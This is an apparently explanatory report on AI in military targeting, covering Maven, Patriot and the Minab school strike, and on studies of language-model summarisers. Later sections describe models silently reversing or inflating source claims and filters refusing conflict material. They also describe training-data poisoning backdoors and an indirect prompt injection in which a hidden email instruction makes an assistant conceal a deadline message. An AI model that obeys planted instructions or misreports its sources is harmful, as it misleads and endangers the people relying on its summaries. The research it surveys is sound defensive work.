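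Ordinary camouflage may hinder recognition software more than any of these special measures. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) supports the claim with Pentagon data from 2024. In those data, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

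The Pentagon figures show that the software made many ordinary errors, but they do not measure how well it handles camouflage. Matviyuk's estimate concerns camouflage, but it comes from one manufacturer and is not backed by a published count. Both sides in Ukraine hide vehicles under nets and trees mainly to escape human observers, so the trouble this causes for software may be a side effect.

### Drones that keep their target when jammed

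Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator in the last few hundred metres of an attack, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. Ukrainian companies have responded with software that takes over at this point. The operator selects a target on the screen, and the software keeps that object in the centre of the camera image as the drone dives, even if the video link fails.

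Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two estimates roughly agree, since one hit takes an average of almost seven drones at a 15 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

This is the closest the Ukrainian evidence comes to a measured effect, but it does not come from a controlled test. Much of the information about these systems comes from the soldiers who use them and the companies that sell them. Crews with better drones may also have better training or choose easier targets. A fair comparison would fly the same kind of drone against similar targets under the same jamming, with the software on and off.

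Bondar's figures and Matviyuk's concern different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A drone that follows an object selected by a person only has to keep sight of it for a few seconds. Matviyuk was talking about software that has to find the target by itself, which is much harder when the target is under a net. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as choosing its own targets, would have to do the harder task. Nobody has published how often it succeeds or what it hits when it fails.

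Decoys can also exploit drones that operate more independently. Once a drone loses its link, its operator can no longer check whether a launcher is a wooden decoy. If the operator has already selected a decoy, good tracking software will keep the drone on course to hit it. According to Livingstone, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times left the final strike decision to a human operator. Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians, but it also gives the operator a last chance to notice a decoy.

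### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented errors by automated weapons involved no deception and no machine learning. Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at both aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software used fixed rules about features such as speed, height and course to classify what the radar detected. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

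On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The board also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

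A day later, the instruments of an American F-16 warned of a radar lock, and the pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out how rare real targets had been. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate produces accidents:

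2 aircraft ÷ 41,000 flights = about 1 in 20,000

2 aircraft ÷ (2 aircraft + 9 missiles) = 18 percent

Patriot was extremely safe by the first calculation, but by the second, almost one in five of these engagements was against a friendly aircraft. The same problem arises when image-recognition software searches thousands of civilian trucks for a few launchers.

The task force also criticised the heavily automatic way crews operated Patriot. Its designers had built it for large missile attacks, in which a slow crew could die, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. A person in each crew formally made the decision, but had little information apart from the software's own classification.

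### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Project Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces in Somalia, in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. In November 2026, Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The Intercept also published the analysis, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The counts below come from a summary of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

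| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. A few very deadly strikes could produce a difference of that size.

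The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the real risk had not changed.

Even a larger difference would not show that AI caused it, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

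AI could still have contributed. Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, so some of the additional strikes may have depended on it. The early models were also unreliable. Manson reports that they correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. But these figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

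To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement. The Pentagon rarely releases this information. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a more cautious claim than the headline might suggest. That is a fair answer to officials and companies who promise greater precision, such as Palantir, which told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures neither support nor disprove Palantir's claim, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died without Maven.

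The counts depend on local reports from places that few outsiders can visit, so Airwars gives minimum figures. If its coverage of Somalia improved over the four years, better recording could explain some of the apparent increase, though nothing published shows that coverage improved.

### The vehicle at Barisha

The 2019 strike near Barisha targeted a vehicle that Maven's software had picked out. It is one of the few strikes in which the public knows what the software contributed. Human observers had missed the vehicle because most American surveillance was directed at al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. The survivor, whom Shabibi identifies as Barakat, said the three people inside were farm workers.

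Without the detection, the vehicle might have driven on unnoticed. A system that misses fewer vehicles can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if the people who receive the detections cannot tell farm workers from fighters.

The public account includes no enemy deception or outdated database, and it is still unclear why the commander considered the vehicle a threat. After the military rejected Barakat's claim, an investigation by the broadcaster NPR led to a second review, but the Pentagon has never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so for more than six years anyone who studied the strike would have counted it as one without AI.

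### How the school in Minab remained a target

At least one US Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The school stood less than 100 yards (about 90 metres) from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school later had its own website and social media accounts. Within days of the strike, an expert told Brumfiel (2026) that American planners might not have updated their list of targets.

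Later reporting supported this explanation. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the warning never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, which still listed it as a military site.

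That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing problems. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

Old satellite images are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for at least three years. It should have prompted someone to check whether the building still belonged to the base, even though a wall does not prove that a building is a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries, and had not made Iran's navy a priority, according to The New York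 Times (2026).

Three sources told CNN that the military also had more direct warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the platform staff use to develop targets had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed these alerts for "expediency". This is compatible with the story of the lost note. An alert about old intelligence would not have shown that the building had become a school, but following it up might have.

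American procedures include target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a proposed target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command had reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it carried out this check.

### How many people died

Early death tolls were higher than later ones. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 deaths. Harding, in *AI at war in Iran*, gave the same total, including 110 schoolgirls. Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

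By September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council had counted 157 deaths, 123 of them children. Airwars' list of identified victims gives the same two figures. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, though the groups in the prosecutor's breakdown add up to 155.

The two matching counts of 157 are probably the best available, but they may not be independent, and no complete list of the dead exists. Foreign journalists need permission from the Iranian authorities to report from the site. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) said in March that the agency had been unable to get there to check the toll. *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Gritten, 2026) gives a figure of at least 177, but this covers both Minab and a second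 strike, on a sports hall in Lamerd.

### What part AI played

The Maven Smart System, with Claude built into it, was in heavy use on the day of the strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace would have left little time to revisit earlier questions about a target once the attack began. The average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because staff had prepared many of the targets before the war and worked on them in parallel.

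Officials and journalists have given different accounts of AI's role in the strike. The New York Times reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and added that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were at fault for supplying Maven with outdated data. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

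These accounts can all be true. The best-supported explanation is that correct information did not reach the official database. If the database listed the building as a naval facility, software that ranked naval facilities could recommend it without any fault in the ranking. No public evidence suggests that an image-recognition model labelled a school as a barracks, or that a language model generated a nonexistent military site. Nor has anyone reported that Iran disguised the base or planted false data.

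AI may still have made the error more likely to lead to a strike. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, a Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI, old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only one of the four causes. Overreliance would mean automation bias among the staff rather than a wrong output from the model.

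Politico reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams responsible for preventing such errors, reducing the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. It is unclear whether a larger team would have caught this error, but one person could not have reviewed a thousand targets in a day.

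Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held the same command, said in October that he believed a human had done so at Minab. Even if both are right, someone who saw only a database entry for a naval facility could approve the strike in good faith without adding any protection. In *AI at war in Iran*, Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House called an AI error possible but hard to establish, because outsiders don't know what intelligence entered the system or how it generated targets.

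### What investigators have left open

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. By 11 March, a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were responsible, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In May, Cooper said the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon has not published its findings, although an official quoted in an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer said it had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

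In March, members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that month that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

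The UN mission published its own conclusions in September. It found that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

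In the mission's view, American planners deliberately hit the building without properly checking what it was, but the mission did not conclude that they knew it was a school. It considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely explanation, as did the civil society groups it cited. The mission had no access to the American targeting records, and Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times without getting an answer. Its finding about what the missiles hit is therefore better supported than any conclusion about what the software contributed.

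Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Software that compares each target with public maps and websites might well have found this school. But if CNN's sources are right, the old platform also produced warnings, and officials ignored them. Better warnings help only if someone has the time to follow them up and the authority to stop the strike.

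### Deception, bad data and missing records

| Case | Enemy action | Who or what was misled, or how the error arose | What the public evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden rocket launchers, Ukraine | Deception | People watching drone video | Missiles fired, but not the share of decoys attacked |
| Gerbera drones, Ukraine | Deception | Radars and their crews | Daily counts that mix several causes |
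| Painted aircraft and ships, Russia | Deception | Probably drone operators | No effect measured |
| Tyres on bombers, Russia | Probably deception | Recognition software, according to Moore | No effect measured |
| Jammed drones, Ukraine | Interference | Nobody; the drone lost its link | Estimated hit rates, without a controlled test |
| Patriot, 2003 | None | Broad rules, poor identification and overtrust | Two friendly aircraft shot down |
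| Strikes in Somalia | None known | Unknown | Civilian deaths, but not which strikes used AI |
| Barisha, 2019 | None known | Possibly a wrong judgement about a correctly detected vehicle | One strike, with disputed facts |
| Minab, 2026 | None known | Outdated target data and missed checks | Death toll, but not AI's contribution |

The confirmed deceptions in this table mostly targeted people or radars. The tyres are the only case in which an official has described an effect on computer vision, and that official gave no figures. None of the strikes on the wrong target has a known link to enemy deception. This does not prove that armies rarely fool each other's recognition software, since both sides have good reasons to keep such cases secret, and a force that missed its target may never learn that its software was fooled.

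Selective reporting biases the public evidence in several directions. Armies publish video of successful drone strikes but not of drones that attacked a bush by mistake. They also publicize decoys that drew fire and say little about those the enemy ignored. Mistaken strikes receive the most attention when they kill many civilians near a camera or a hospital, while one that destroys an empty building may leave no public record.

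Data on error rates for targeting systems are especially scarce. Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong in 10 percent of cases, according to Amaral, a widely repeated figure. Harding cites reports that staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target. The 10 percent applies to the system's list of people, so the share of strikes on wrongly identified people depends on how many of these errors the checks removed.

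In 2025, US Africa Command, which carries out the strikes in Somalia, stopped sharing information about the civilian harm they cause, according to Common Dreams. This makes it harder to repeat a comparison like the one by Airwars for newer versions of Maven.

Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems in Iran largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This fits what is known about Minab, but officials who ran or supported such programmes have an interest in defending them. To check the claim, an independent investigator would need records showing, for each strike, whether software proposed the target, how old the intelligence was, who checked it and for how long, and what the missile hit. The Pentagon's unpublished investigation may contain much of this for Minab, but nobody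 outside the military knows whether such records exist for most other strikes.

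## Experiments on language models that summarise documents

Outsiders cannot inspect the summaries that military staff read before a strike, but researchers can give similar language models public documents, such as news stories, medical notes and think-tank reports, and count the mistakes. Some of these tests measure ordinary errors, while others measure how often an attacker can cause one.

### How a summarising system works

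A system that answers questions from a large archive starts with a search. The software has already split every document into passages, typically a paragraph or two long. When an analyst asks a question, it ranks the passages by the words they share with the question and, separately, by how close they are to it in meaning. Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026), in *GeopoliticalQA*, combined the two rankings with this formula:

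score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by words) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning)

Their system passed the eight highest-scoring passages to the model. Suppose an analyst asks whether an enemy brigade has moved its bridging equipment to a river, and uses the equipment's code name. The only report containing the code name ranks first in the search by words, but if the search by meaning does not return it, its combined score is 0.016. Vaguer reports that rank around 20th in both searches score about 0.025 and can fill all eight places. The model then never receives the best report, and the summary does not show that it is missing.

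Next, the software copies the chosen passages, without their surrounding text, into the model's input with the question and instructions on how to answer. If one passage describes the 4th Brigade at the river and another describes the 14th Brigade's bridging equipment, the model may merge the two and attribute the equipment to the 4th Brigade.

When the model then writes the summary, it may drop a caveat, for example by changing "may have moved" to "has moved". It may also add a claim that no source supports, such as that an attack will follow within days. This is called a *hallucination*. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), summaries that paraphrase are more prone to false statements than summaries that copy the most important sentences. But copying a sentence can also lose a caveat if the caveat is in the next sentence.

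Finally, the system attaches citations. A citation can lead to a real, relevant page that does not support the claim. In the example, it might lead to a report that describes the brigade but never mentions bridges.

### Why a 98 percent accurate model often writes a faulty summary

Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, each claim has a 98 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is:

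0.98²⁰ = 0.67

Only 67 percent of summaries are free of error. For 95 percent to be free of error, each claim would have to be right 99.7 percent of the time.

Real errors tend to come in groups. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM gave about a set of documents. Twelve contained hallucinations, and Gemini's faulty answers had four each on average. At 98 percent accuracy, a summary of 20 claims contains 0.4 errors on average. If those errors occur four to a summary, only one summary in ten is faulty. An analyst who finds one error therefore has good reason to check the rest of that summary.

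NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents with explicit citations, hallucinated in two of 15 answers, compared with six of 15 for ChatGPT and four of ten for Gemini. These samples are too small for a firm ranking of the tools.

### Tests on intelligence-style reports

The test by Solopova and colleagues resembles an intelligence analyst's work more closely than most tests do. They collected 415 reports on wars, sanctions, cyber threats and similar subjects from 122 publishers, including think tanks and official bodies. A language model wrote 5,525 questions and answers from these reports. The team tested the search and the writing separately. In the writing test, six freely available models received the right passages, so a failed search could not cause their errors. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 1 to 3, and the team counted any answer graded 1 or 2 as flawed.

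| Type of question | Searches that found none of the needed passages | Average share of needed passages found | Flawed answers by the best model, with the right passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 7% | 89% | 28% |
| Comparative | 6% | 88% | 38% |
| Inferential | 6% | 82% | 47% |
| About risks | 4% | 78% | 70% |

The search nearly always found something useful but often missed part of the evidence. The model did worst on questions about risks, which are probably the ones a commander cares about most. The 70 percent figure is uncertain because it probably rests on about ten answers. The writing test used 250 questions, and only about 4 percent of the benchmark's questions concern risks. A grade of 2 also covers minor flaws. Serious hallucinations appeared in 9 percent of the best model's answers.

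That model, Llama-3.3-70B, dates from 2024, so current commercial models may do better. But the content filters of commercial services often blocked text about conflict and humanitarian crises, so Solopova and colleagues wrote their questions with a model on their own computer. In a military system, such a filter could keep important reports out of a summary.

An older paper, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports about hacking groups. The models gave inconsistent information, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

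### How "may" becomes "is"

Intelligence analysts choose words such as "possibly" and "likely" with care, because a commander may act on the difference. Most evidence on whether models preserve such words comes from science and medicine. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared the certainty of each original with that of the new version.

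The models changed how certain a finding sounded in 12.5 to 75 percent of outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Some changed it most when they rewrote a finding as a newspaper story, partly because they replaced cautious verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered". Judgements of certainty are subjective, and the people who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements matched their average better than a typical individual's did.

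The effect can also grow with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Intelligence often goes through similar repeated rewording, as each headquarters summarises the summaries it receives from below.

A more careful prompt makes models less likely to state uncertain findings as definite, but they still do it too often. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that in clinical summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned 42 percent of the uncertain findings it kept into definite statements. A prompt that guarded against this cut the figure to 25 percent. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the same change cut it from 38 to 29 percent.

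Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which human writers also inflated scientific findings, doing so for around 30 percent of those they reported in the media. The methods differ too much to compare this figure directly with the results for the models.

### Claims that the model disbelieves

An analyst may need to know what an enemy newspaper claims even when the claim is false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report such claims as written. The study produced 940 pairs of short documents that differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models had learned in training in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99 percent of the documents that agreed with its training but only 67 percent of those that contradicted it.

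How a model fails matters as much as how often. On sensitive subjects, such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused to summarise 47 percent of the documents with a disbelieved claim, and readers can easily notice a refusal. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim in 47 percent of these documents without saying so, which misled the reader about the source. It had done this in only 6 percent before a late training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this stage penalises a model heavily for repeating a harmful claim and only mildly for an unfaithful summary.

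Step-by-step reasoning made some larger models less faithful in reporting disbelieved claims. Llama-3.1-70B reported 70 percent of these claims faithfully without reasoning first and 54 percent when it did.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models summarised documents far more faithfully when they had no firm beliefs about the subject, as with open scientific questions. Zahraei and colleagues did not test military documents, but models probably have no firm beliefs about most troop movements either. The risk of an unfaithful summary may be greater when a true report describes something that seems impossible, such as an attack by an ally.

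### Citations that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with citations. Software then opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right subject | Pages that supported the claim |
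|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A reader who only clicks on the leading models' links will find that nearly all work and most look relevant. The last column may understate how many citations are correct, because the judge marked a citation as wrong whenever it was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model had not meant it to cover them all.

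Citation accuracy was higher in other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which it ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with web search. Even at 94 percent, a summary with 20 citations would have about a 71 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation if errors were independent.

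Web search mainly helps language models avoid inventing sources. In a benchmark described by The Decoder, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6 to 7 percent. Its rate of content that the references did not support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent, but GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was still 51.6 percent with search.

In the experiment by Onweller and colleagues, more searching made citations worse. When they raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150 per report, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed relevant, so the models were apparently finding suitable pages but losing track of what each one contained. This is worrying for military systems, because armed forces use them to take in more material than people can read.

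### Other languages and human writers

Much intelligence arrives in foreign languages. In the largest multilingual test, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked AI assistants' answers to questions about the news in 14 languages. Forty-five percent of the answers misrepresented the news, whatever the language, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* adds that 31 percent had serious problems with sources and 20 percent contained hallucinated or outdated details. The full EBU and BBC report notes that the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study.

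*AraHalluEval* (2025) tested a range of models and found that the most common errors in Arabic summaries were invented content and contradictions of the source. Neither study used intercepted messages or soldiers' slang, which would probably be harder to summarise.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The material included very long documents, groups of related documents and European legal texts in 24 languages. Readers who didn't know who or what had written the summaries ranked the human one above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons.

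On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for faithfulness and useful information. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence, so fluent writing is a poor sign of an accurate summary. The gaps in faithfulness are modest, though, and the comparison left out speed. A headquarters with ten minutes and 300 reports cannot get a careful human summary of them all, and without a model it may have to leave most of them unread.

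### Planted documents and false websites

An enemy can mislead a summarising system without any technical attack by planting a false document where the system's search will find it. The search ranks passages by their words and meaning, not their truth, so a forged report with the right names and places can rank highly. Several versions of the same forgery can push the true report out of the search results and look like independent confirmation. The summary may then follow its sources exactly, cite them correctly and still be false. Forgeries also deceive human analysts, but an analyst who reads the original may notice a wrong letterhead or an odd phrase that a summary leaves out.

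Some propaganda seems to be meant more for software than for people. A group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit the sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of its tests. Later that year, a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers. The study suggested that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable pages on a subject are scarce.

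The two results depend heavily on the questions asked. NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods that the network had spread, so its figure applies to cases where a user raises one of them. The shortage of reliable pages is the more serious problem for intelligence work, because in the first hours after an attack in a remote area, an enemy's false pages may be the only ones available.

### How few documents can poison a model

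False pages can also enter the text from which a model learns. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such pages an attacker would need to create a backdoor, this time triggered by a phrase instead of a mark in a picture. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion internal numbers, or parameters.

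The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poison. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For the largest model, the poisoned share of the training text was:

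420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 tokens = 0.00016 percent

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For this model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Almost anyone can publish 250 web pages, though the attacker must also get them past the developer's filters and into the training text.

Gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice, so the experiment does not show that 250 poisoned pages could make a model misreport troop movements. In further tests, Souly and colleagues taught one model to switch from English to German after a trigger and others to answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The leading commercial models are probably much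 larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, so the result may not apply to them.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is possible because the software copies documents into the same stream of text as the analyst's request. The model may therefore treat an instruction hidden in a document as if it came from the analyst.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, organised a public competition to measure how often such injections work. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email told the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

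The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real enemy would find the task harder without this information, but can try many documents and needs only one to work.

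Anthropic published newer figures in September 2026, in the safety document for Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, with and without a filter that checks incoming text for hidden instructions. These are the results with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Tasks with at least one success, no filter | Tasks with at least one success, with filter |
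|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. A persistent attacker still got through at least once in almost half the tasks. The conditions favoured the attacker, whose software had practised on the same tasks against earlier Claude models.

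Attack success rates also vary greatly by task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, the chance of at least one successful attack within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios, The Decoder reported, although OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

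Tests with a fixed list of known attacks give more reassuring results. On one such list, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 24 to 53 percent against most other companies' models. Anthropic itself warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

Nearly all these tests count harmful actions, such as sending out private data. A summarising system can also do damage by omitting a paragraph or softening a warning, so the published rates do not measure how often an enemy could distort an intelligence summary.

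### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence against prompt injection is to separate instructions from data. Developers mark documents as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside them. They can also limit what the system can do, for example by preventing it from sending messages or deleting files, though an enemy could still make it write a misleading summary.

Training on more attacks does not always improve the separation. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which AI agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of attacks. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of how many different tricks the model has learned to resist. The separation also does not protect against a planted document that contains a lie but no instruction.

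Software can trace each claim in a summary to its source by requiring a supporting passage for every sentence and rejecting any sentence without one. This catches hallucinations and bad citations, as long as something checks that the passage supports the claim. It cannot find a report that the search missed or a warning that the model left out, because there is no sentence to trace. It also cannot tell a true source from a forged one. For that, the system has to record who published each document and when, and whether several documents repeat a single original.

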